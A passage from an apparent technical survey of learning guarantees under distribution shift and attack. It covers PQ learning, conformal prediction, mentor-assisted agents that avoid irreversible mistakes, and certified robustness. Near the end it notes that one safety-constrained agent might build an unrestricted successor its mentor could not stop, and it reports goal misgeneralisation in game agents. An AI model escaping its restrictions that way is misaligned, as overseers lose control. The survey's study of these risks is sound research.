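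The bank also rejects some honest payments. Each rejected gap contains at least 32 of the 1,000 new payments, so there are at most 31 such gaps. An average gap receives about 0.1% of ordinary payments, so the bank turns away about 3% of honest ones. With a limit of 10 instead of 31, the error rate falls to 1%, but the bank may have to reject 90 gaps and 9% of honest payments. The product of the error rate and the share of honest payments rejected stays near 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the best balance has both near 1/√n. An opponent who knows the records can raise the 3% to about 14% by filling the widest gaps.

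### PQ learning and Rejectron

The general framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q, and produces a classifier h and a set S. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the right answer to x. The first term is the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects. The second is the share of new inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. P and Q can be any distributions at all, but f must be the same for both, which excludes concept shift. It must also belong to a known class C of finite VC dimension d.

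The algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train a classifier h from C that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Search C for a rival that also makes no mistakes on the training examples, but disagrees with h on as many as possible of the new inputs that are still accepted.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree, including any that arrive later, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

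An ordinary training program can carry out the search using an artificial dataset. This dataset contains every training example n + 1 times with its usual label, and every accepted new input once with the opposite of h's prediction. A classifier that makes the fewest errors on this dataset must first fit the training examples, and then disagree with h on as many of the accepted inputs as possible.

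The error bound holds because the true f makes no mistakes on the training examples, so it is one of the possible rivals. When the search stops, no rival disagrees with h on more than ε of the new inputs, so f doesn't either, and h's error rate on them is at most ε. Each round rejects more than ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, because h and its rivals agree on all of them. It will therefore rarely reject future inputs from P.

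In numbers, let

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most ε* of the inputs from P, and accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of the inputs from Q. For a VC dimension of 10 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing at most 1% rejections and 2% errors requires about 14 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error shrinks as √(d/n), compared with d/n in ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 examples, these rates are 1% and 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the gap results from allowing an arbitrary Q.

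PQ learning is consistent with Fang and colleagues' result that nobody can learn to detect all unfamiliar inputs, because a PQ learner sees examples of the new inputs and may accept an unfamiliar one as long as its answer is right. PQ learning also assumes that one of the known answers is always right, so for a scooter the delivery robot would need an answer such as "not a bicycle" in addition to "bicycle" and "pushchair".

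### What the attacker can still do

A similar guarantee holds against an opponent who knows h and the algorithm and then chooses the whole batch of new inputs. Errors and rejected honest inputs each make up at most a small share of the batch. The limit on rejections matters because it prevents the spammer from making the filter block large numbers of honest users.

The guarantee requires the opponent to finish the batch before the learner chooses S. That works for a platform that can run its filter every night and take down pictures it accepted during the day, but not for a car, which has to decide whether to brake before the rest of the day's camera images arrive. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so under a 1% error limit the filter can still accept a hundred bad pictures in a batch of 10,000.

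Goldwasser and colleagues tested the repeated-error attack on classifiers trained on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. Half of the first test set came from the same source as the training data. The other half came from a simulated attacker, who took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, then a leading selective classifier, had an error rate of 77% on this test. Its error rate was 0.8% on a second test, which replaced the attacker's images with capitals. A very simple method related to Rejectron did well on both tests. It trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones and rejects whatever looks new. SelectiveNet was bound to lose the first comparison because it chose S without seeing the test images, but its result on capitals shows that a system can do well on a natural shift and still be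 vulnerable to attack.

### Why nobody can promise few rejections

The definition limits rejections on P, although users would care more about rejections on Q. No learner can promise few of those. If every new scan shows a disease that was absent from the training data, the learner has no basis for an answer, and a limit on rejections would force it to guess. What one can prove is

rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + TV(P, Q),

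where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. In the hazard example, the hazard grew from 0.01% of cases to 1%, which makes the distance 0.99%. A system that rejects the hazard and nothing else rejects 0.01% of cases before the change and 1% after it, exactly as much as the bound allows. When P and Q have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the system may reject everything.

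Another bound covers inputs that are at most Λ times as common as they were under P. Rejections of these inputs, as a share of all new inputs, are at most Λ times the rejection rate on P. For example, if a system rejects 0.1% of inputs from P, then rejections of inputs that are now at most five times as common make up at most 0.5% of all new inputs.

Rejections can also be unfair. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for tasks like guessing gender from photographs, where a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces might reject dark-skinned ones far more often. They would prefer that developers collect better data or not use machine learning for the task.

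The assumption that C contains a perfect classifier is important. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P will both be below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%. On questions where people disagree, such as whether a message is offensive, η is probably much larger.

### Guarantees for a single answer

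A limit on the share of errors doesn't guarantee that any particular patient's scan is read correctly. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that guarantee individual answers and abstain when they can't.

The best reliable learner predicts only on inputs where every classifier in the class that fits the training data perfectly gives the same answer. These inputs form the agreement region. The shared answer must be right, because the true classifier is one of those that fit the data. No reliable learner can cover more than this region, because if two of these classifiers disagree on an input, either could be the true one.

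The learner doesn't need to see any new inputs in advance, and it doesn't matter who sends them. But the agreement region may be tiny. In the easy fraud case, it contains everything except the two uncertain strips. In the hard case, it contains only the 1,000 amounts already in the records, so the learner would abstain on every new amount. Rejectron can answer most new amounts because it allows a small share of errors.

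Balcan and colleagues add a reliability radius to deal with attackers who alter an input. In the version where the answer has to suit the original input, the learner looks for the largest surrounding region throughout which all the fitting classifiers give the same answer. In the easy fraud case, a payment of €420 has a radius of at least 80, because every amount from €340 to €500 is certainly fraudulent. If an attacker changed the amount by less than €80 before the bank saw it, the original payment was fraudulent too. This is a stronger guarantee than the usual robustness certificate, which guarantees only that a small change won't alter the answer. A classifier that gives every input the same answer would always earn that certificate, even when the answer is wrong.

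Under distribution shift, the guarantees stay valid, but the share of inputs that get one changes. Balcan and colleagues bound this share for cases such as flat boundaries and smooth, single-peaked distributions. The share would probably be much smaller for large neural networks. When a network is flexible enough to fit almost any labels, other versions of it can fit the training data equally well and disagree with it nearly everywhere else. A learner that applied this definition literally would therefore hardly ever answer.

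*Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents*, a follow-up presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, places these results in a wider programme. The programme began with guarantees against poisoned training data, which matter more now that anyone can generate fake online reviews in bulk. It has since added guarantees against people who adjust their own data to get a better decision.

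### The cost of computing, and policies that stop

Rejectron relies on a program that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which is an NP-hard problem even for very simple classes. Accepting or rejecting a whole test set at once is no easier than judging each input. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves this by showing how to turn any efficient algorithm that rejects whole test sets into one that rejects single inputs. Both tasks are therefore hard without assumptions about the training distribution, even for classifiers with a flat boundary. An efficient algorithm for either would also solve the decades-old open problem of learning formulas in disjunctive normal form (lists of conditions joined by "or").

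Klivans and colleagues also found that efficient PQ learning becomes possible for flat boundaries, whatever the two distributions are, if the learner may request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another method, which fits a polynomial to the training data instead of searching for the best classifier, then compares old and new inputs to choose S.

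*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to policies that act over many steps. The learner gets an expert's recorded actions in a familiar environment. From the new environment, it gets only the states the expert passed through, for example dashcam footage from another city without the steering commands. It picks a policy that fits the recorded actions, along with a small group of validators, which are other policies that fit them equally well. In the new environment, it follows its policy until one of the validators would act differently, and then stops.

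A small group of validators is enough. Suppose K validators and one more policy are drawn at random from the same pool. All K + 1 are interchangeable, so the chance that the extra one departs from the chosen policy before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators, that is at most 1%. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a guarantee that holds whichever of the policies that fit the demonstrations is the expert's. K doesn't depend on the length of the task. If Rejectron were applied separately at every step, the number of demonstrations would grow with the square of the number of steps, a factor of 10,000 for a task of 100 steps.

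The method needs an expert who has already been in the new environment, and it ignores any harm that occurs after the policy stops. Ignoring later harm is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but less so for one that stops on a level crossing.

### Prediction sets

A system that can't abstain can sometimes hedge by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed, builds such a set from the output of any model.

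Suppose the delivery company's model predicts that a parcel will take 20 minutes. The company measures how far off the model was on 99 past deliveries that weren't used to train it, then sorts these errors by size. The 90th smallest is 6 minutes, so the company promises delivery in 14 to 26 minutes. If the new delivery is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and so no larger than 6 minutes.

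The argument holds even for a bad model, though its larger errors lead to wider sets. But it holds only if the deliveries are exchangeable, which means that the 100 deliveries were as likely to occur in any one order as in any other. I.i.d. data meet this condition, but deliveries at the start of an icy week do not, because the newest errors will tend to be the largest.

The 90% is also an average over deliveries. If one delivery in nine is a long trip, the sets could cover 95% of the short trips and only half of the long ones. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, note that no method can give exact coverage for every individual input from a finite sample without assumptions. What they offer instead is coverage for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. With a target of 90%, coverage in a group is at least 90% and at most

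90% + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of inputs).

With 50 groups and 100,000 examples, a group that makes up 2% of inputs is covered at most 92.5% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the sets may be much wider than necessary. The method also handles chosen shifts in how common the known inputs are, but a type of input that has never occurred can't be on the list.

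### Adjusting after every answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up exchangeability altogether. Let α be the miss rate the company is aiming for, say 0.1. Instead of always using the 90th percentile of past errors, adaptive conformal inference uses the 1 − α(t) quantile, and changes α(t) after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

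Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.009, which widens the next set. A hit raises α(t) by 0.001, which narrows the next set slightly, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

α(t) can't run away. If it drops below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next prediction is a hit and α(t) rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and α(t) falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

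α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses),

and since the left side is never large, the number of misses can't stray far from αT:

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

The derivation makes no assumption about where the data come from, so the bound holds for any sequence, including one that an opponent chooses while watching the algorithm.

With a target of 0.1, a starting value of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the right side is 91/T. After 10,000 steps it is 0.0091, so the miss rate lies between about 9.1% and 10.9%. After 1,000 steps it is 0.091, and the miss rate may be as high as 19.1%. After 100 steps it is 0.91, which allows any miss rate from 0% to 100%. A larger step size tightens the bound early on. With γ = 0.1, the right side is only 0.1 after 100 steps. But then two misses in a row take α(t) from 0.1 to −0.08, and the company's next prediction has to include every possible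 arrival time.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, including four they chose because a fixed level had clearly failed on them. Over windows of 500 trading days, the adaptive sets' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would if misses were random and independent. This was true of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when the fixed level did badly. Gibbs and Candès also predicted county results in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties by time zone. Coverage with a fixed level dropped whenever a new time zone began to report, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

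### What a correct average can hide

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 predictions concern dangerous situations. A method that misses the truth in all of these and nowhere else still meets a guarantee of exactly a 10% miss rate.

An opponent can make adaptive conformal inference miss many times in a row while keeping its overall miss rate low. Starting from α(t) = 0.1, the opponent sends 500 easy cases that the model predicts almost exactly. The prediction sets contain every correct answer, so α(t) climbs to 0.6 and the sets shrink until they reach only as far as the 40th percentile of past errors. The opponent then sends hard cases. Each miss lowers α(t) by only 0.009, so the opponent can cause 67 misses in a row before the sets contain everything. Over all 567 steps, the miss rate is under 12%. An ordinary run of quiet weather before a storm could have a similar but less extreme effect.

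Prediction sets can achieve long-run average coverage without being informative. A program that outputs the set of all possible answers nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time meets a 90% long-run coverage target exactly. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) objects to long-run coverage in general because it ensures neither that the sets are reliable at any particular time nor that they are informative. Bastani and colleagues had earlier criticised adaptive conformal inference because it may achieve coverage by reacting to past mistakes, alternating between sets that are too narrow and too wide without ever settling on the right width.

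*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) responds to that criticism with a version that adjusts its own step size. The new version runs eight copies of the algorithm, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. In simulations, it reacted faster to sudden changes than two rival methods but did slightly worse when nothing changed. Its theoretical bound applies to every stretch of a chosen length, not just the whole run, and grows with how much the ideal α(t) moves during that stretch.

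This is an improvement because a long quiet period can no longer offset a bad week, but the bound is still numerically weak. For a stretch of 500 steps with no drift, one of its terms is about 0.7, on a loss that can hardly exceed 0.9. The new version also no longer guarantees the exact long-run average unless it gradually stops favouring recent data, though Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in practice.

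Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, also studies how narrow the sets can be, comparing an algorithm's intervals with the best fixed interval in hindsight. If the data arrive in random order, an algorithm can match that interval's length and come arbitrarily close to the target coverage. If the order is arbitrary, any algorithm that keeps its average length within a given factor of the best interval's must, on some sequences, make several times as many mistakes as the target allows. The multiple depends on that factor and on the range of scales in the problem. No single algorithm can be the best possible in both settings, so a developer has to decide in advance whether to design for random or adversarial order.

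### Somebody has to supply the answers

Adaptive conformal inference also requires, after each prediction, feedback on whether the set contained the true answer. Forecasts of stock prices and vote counts get this feedback automatically. But a medical diagnosis may take months to confirm, and after a filter deletes a message, nobody may ever check whether it was spam. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès listed delayed answers and answers that arrive in large batches as open problems.

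*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies prediction sets when feedback is partial and may come from an adversary. Its method treats each possible set width as an option in a repeated game and learns which one does best. It also uses the fact that if a set misses the correct answer, every narrower set would have missed it too. In the long run, the share of sets that contain the correct answer still approaches the target.

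PQ learning needs only a batch of inputs from the new environment, not the answers, so it can be used in some places where the adaptive method can't. When people supply the answers for the adaptive method, some may lie, like the spammer with a few hundred accounts. The prediction sets then still miss near 10% of the reported answers, but the bound no longer limits how often they miss the true ones.

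## Can an agent avoid irreversible mistakes it has never seen?

The guarantees for predictions limit how often a system errs, which is useful if the system can carry on after each error. A delivery robot can't carry on after driving into a canal. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so at each step. Its average loss per step is tiny, but its chance of driving into the canal within 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

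### Average risk and total risk

Most learning algorithms with a formal guarantee have sublinear regret, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T. The average per step then goes to zero, but the total can still grow without limit. If each step adds some risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how fast that risk shrinks as T grows:

| Risk per step | Total risk, T = 10,000 | Total risk, T = 1,000,000 |
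|---|---|---|
| 1/√T | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1/T | 63% | 63% |
| 1/T^1.5 | 1% | 0.1% |

Average regret goes to zero in all three rows, but only the last has subconstant regret, meaning that total regret also goes to zero. To achieve this, an agent set up for a longer run has to take so much less risk at each step that its total risk is lower. The total doesn't fall during a single run, because risk already taken still counts.

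### A mentor who can be asked

An agent can't learn which actions are fatal by trying them. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent with no other information can only guess. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a mentor, such as a human operator. At each step, the agent receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen. It either picks an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action.

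The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) of an action y_t is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of all the payoffs is the chance of getting through the whole run. The agent's regret is

R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

where π^m(x) is the action the mentor would take for input x. If the mentor would survive the run with a probability of 99% and the agent with 95%, the regret is 0.04.

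The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely doesn't learn how large the risk was. All of the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, so it needs a reason to think that an answer for one input also applies to another. The model supplies this through an assumption called local generalisation:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

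If the agent faces x but uses the mentor's answer for x′, its chance of surviving the step changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

For example, suppose the delivery robot meets flooded streets, and x is the depth of the water in centimetres. The operator drives through up to 10 cm of water and turns back if it is deeper. If L is 0.001 per centimetre, a robot that meets 12 cm of water and uses the operator's answer for 8 cm adds at most 0.4 percentage points of risk. The assumption also means that the danger can't jump at the operator's limit, so at 10.1 cm, driving through can be only very slightly riskier than turning back.

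### Why an agent that rarely asks can fail

Plaut and colleagues first prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as T grows. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

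The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the safe action can differ between sections. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in the next.

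Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 steps. The average risk from a wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 0.001%. With a million sections, the risk from each wrong action would be low enough that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it always chose wrongly.

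### When asking works

The agent fails in that example because the mentor's answers follow no pattern that it could learn from a few questions. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks inputs one at a time can force on the best learner. The inputs can then be anything.
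- The class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. This means that the opponent picks a distribution instead of an exact input, and can't make any region more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution.

The flood example meets only the second condition. Rules of the form "drive through up to a certain depth" have a VC dimension of 1, but an opponent could force endless mistakes by choosing water depths ever closer to the operator's limit.

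Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret and rate of asking both go to zero as T grows. It runs a version of Hedge, an established learning algorithm that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. At random steps, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. At other steps, it draws a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights. It then searches the inputs for which the mentor chose the action this policy proposes and finds the one most similar to the current input. If that input is farther away than a set radius, the agent asks the mentor.

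Suppose the robot has stored "drive" for 3 cm and 6 cm and "turn back" for 15 cm, and the radius is 1 cm. At 6.5 cm, Hedge proposes driving. The nearest "drive" answer is 0.5 cm away, so the robot drives. If that is a mistake, it adds at most 0.05 percentage points of risk. At 14.5 cm, Hedge again proposes driving. The stored answer 0.5 cm away is "turn back", and the nearest "drive" answer is 8.5 cm away, so the robot asks.

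The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the most that each can cost. Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The radius limits the cost of each departure, because local generalisation caps it at L times the radius. For inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers are roughly:

| Steps | Radius | Mistakes | Total added risk | Share of steps with a question |
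|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The longer run contains ten times as many mistakes, but each is a hundredth as severe. The same bound holds if one adds the losses instead of multiplying the payoffs, so it also covers a series of smaller irreversible harms.

### When one mistake changes everything that follows

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, which can hide the worst consequence of a mistake. After a robot drives into a canal, for example, it may do as well as anyone could from there, so the comparison can miss the harm of being in the canal.

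*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent may never be able to leave some states. Regret is now the difference in total reward between a run by the mentor and a separate run by the agent from the same starting point. A robot that gets permanently stuck at the first step can therefore have a regret of almost T.

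Under similar assumptions, with local generalisation now applied to the transition probabilities, the regret and the number of questions both grow at most about as fast as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. The proof needs the subconstant bound on catastrophe. Roughly speaking, the total chance that the agent's mistakes lead it somewhere the mentor would not have gone is at most T^(−1/(2n+2)), and going there can cost it up to T in reward. Multiplying the two gives the formula.

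The regret is only sublinear, but it limits early disasters because it includes all the reward lost afterward. With one dimension and a million steps, the average loss is about 3% of the maximum reward, again leaving out constants. The chance of losing everything at the start can't be much higher than that. A disaster at the last step reduces the total reward very little, so the separate bound on catastrophe still matters.

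### What the guarantee takes for granted

Regret measures only the gap between the agent and its mentor. If the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of driving into a canal at each step, an agent with zero regret also has a 63% chance of driving into it within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better not to use AI for it.

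The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. At one step per second, the million-step run in the table would mean a question about every ten seconds for nearly twelve days. The mentor's policy has to stay the same throughout, because stored answers become dangerous if a new rule makes them wrong.

Similar situations must also call for similar actions, an assumption called local generalisation. On an X-ray, a spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue, a suitable measure of distance would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the whole measure, only the exact distance to its nearest relevant stored answer. Plaut and colleagues compare knowing this distance to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which Fang and colleagues showed to be impossible without assumptions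 about the unknown inputs. Without local generalisation, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The agent would then have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible in general even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO agents in CoinRun, a video game in which agents are known to learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Letting the agents ask for help consistently improved their performance. But the methods that relied on an agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes, which is too late if a mistake is irreversible. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, so these methods were unlikely to detect a change involving the coin.

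The theorem also becomes weak when inputs have many dimensions. With ten dimensions, again leaving out constants, the later algorithm asks for help at about 53% of a million steps, and halving that share takes about four million times as many steps. Starting with a set of recorded situations might reduce the share considerably, but the theorem doesn't include one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) offers a benchmark for a different version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training and must decide during use when to hand over control.

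The agent must also know in advance how long it will run. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard trick removes this requirement by starting with a short horizon and doubling it at each restart. This still gives sublinear regret, but the bounds on catastrophe for the successive runs add up to a constant, so total risk is no longer guaranteed to go to zero.

### Pessimism about possible worlds

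*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. The agent considers many possible models of the world and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

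Suppose a robot can cross a frozen canal or take a detour. In one plausible model the ice holds, and crossing is worth 0.9. In another the ice breaks, and the robot never earns any reward again. The detour is worth 0.6 in both models. The robot compares the options by their worst cases, so it takes the detour. If the detour might also be fatal, both options have a worst case of zero, and the robot defers to its mentor.

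The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor might do much better. To check, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor. With probability 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking goes to zero.

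The safety result concerns any event E that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model. The proof uses a "doom" model, which agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the doom model always keeps the same fraction c_E of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the doom model stays among those the agent considers, and causing E always has a worst case of zero.

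The designers don't have to describe E, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise the danger as long as the mentor never causes E itself. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, reducing the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

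The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods for this reason, but their algorithm also needs a lot of computation because it keeps a weight for every candidate policy. With a VC dimension of 10, one input dimension and a million steps, their bound allows about 10^56 candidates. Both approaches are better seen as proofs of what is possible than as designs for a robot.

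*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the Bayesian agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could gain it little and lose it a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, this happens by the time it predicts a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever. It also lets a mentor take over at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does, and these takeovers become less frequent over time.

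Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a bound on how often it falls short of its best mentor. It performs about as well as that mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or 10,000 steps in a million, ignoring constants. It also never causes a given event before a mentor does, provided that L is large enough. But the L that the theorem requires doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, and exceeds 10^30 for a program of 100 bits. The bound on how often the agent hands over to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, so for such events it would allow a handover at every step of any realistic run.

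The agent can't be computed exactly either. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may avoid achievements that are beyond all its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its restrictions, and that a mentor might be unable to stop this successor.

### Learning safely without a mentor

An agent without a mentor has to gather its own evidence, and doing so may use up its safety margin. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a machine that may be healthy or worn. A command u between 0 and 1 earns a reward of u. On a worn machine, it also uses up u² of a total heat margin of 2. After each command, the controller gets a noisy reading that is slightly higher on average if the machine is worn.

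Until the controller has good evidence that the machine is healthy, the squares of its commands can't add up to more than 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, commands within that limit yield at most 1 nat (a unit of information based on natural logarithms) of evidence, however long the controller waits. Over T = 1 million steps, keeping the risk of a wrong decision below 1/T² takes about 28 nats. A controller that knew the machine was healthy would earn a total reward of 1 million, but one that stays within the limit earns at most about 1,400. Saligrama proves that in this case the loss from caution grows in proportion to T, whatever safe method the controller uses.

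An agent can't justify a risky command with evidence from trying it, because that evidence arrives only after the agent has taken the risk. A robot that tests ice by driving onto it has this problem. But some experiments are both safe and informative. In Saligrama's braking example, the controller can learn safely by braking as hard as possible. It can repeat this until it has enough data, and its regret then grows no faster than about √(T log T).

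## What does an adaptive attacker do to a measured level of safety?

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses inputs in response to it, so a failure rate that developers measured beforehand may no longer hold. This differs from a natural hazard such as thin ice, which doesn't get thinner because a robot has learned to test it.

### Threat models and robust error

Formally, a threat model consists of a set of permitted changes Δ and a statement of what the attacker knows about the system. For images, Δ often contains every change up to a certain size. The robust error of a classifier f is its worst error over that set, averaged over inputs x with correct answers y:

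robust error = E[ max over δ in Δ of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An input counts as an error if any change in Δ makes the answer wrong, however unlikely that change would be by chance. If Δ permits no changes, robust error is the same as ordinary error, and adding changes to Δ can raise it but never lower it.

Random testing can miss this worst case almost completely. Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels lies at a distance of 1 from it. Each of the photograph's 150,528 values runs from 0 to 1. An attacker who knows the boundary can cross it with a change only slightly longer than 1, which could mean altering every value by about 0.3% of its range. Random noise runs mostly parallel to the boundary, so even noise a hundred times as long would cross it only about once in 19,000 tries.

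### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a proof that no change in Δ can alter the answer. The clearest example is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every value, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this method.

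Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The system's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16. An attacker could use a change of that length to alter one value by its whole range, or a thousand values by about 9 of 255 brightness levels.

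The proof shows that, of all classifiers that give the top answer 99% of the time, the easiest to fool has a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations (1.16 units) from the image. If the attacker moves the image 0.6 units towards the boundary, 87% of the noisy copies still get the original answer. At 1.16 units the share falls to half, and beyond that the majority changes. No other classifier with the same p_A does worse, so the guarantee holds for a neural network of any size.

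In practice, nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet. Their method had at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if the network classified all 100,000 copies the same way, the certified radius with σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9, because a finite sample can't show that p_A is exactly 1.

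More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. At a radius of 0.5, the best smoothed classifier gave a correct and certified answer on 49% of ImageNet images and had an accuracy of 67% without an attack. These figures were 37% and 57% at a radius of 1, and 12% and 44% at a radius of 3.

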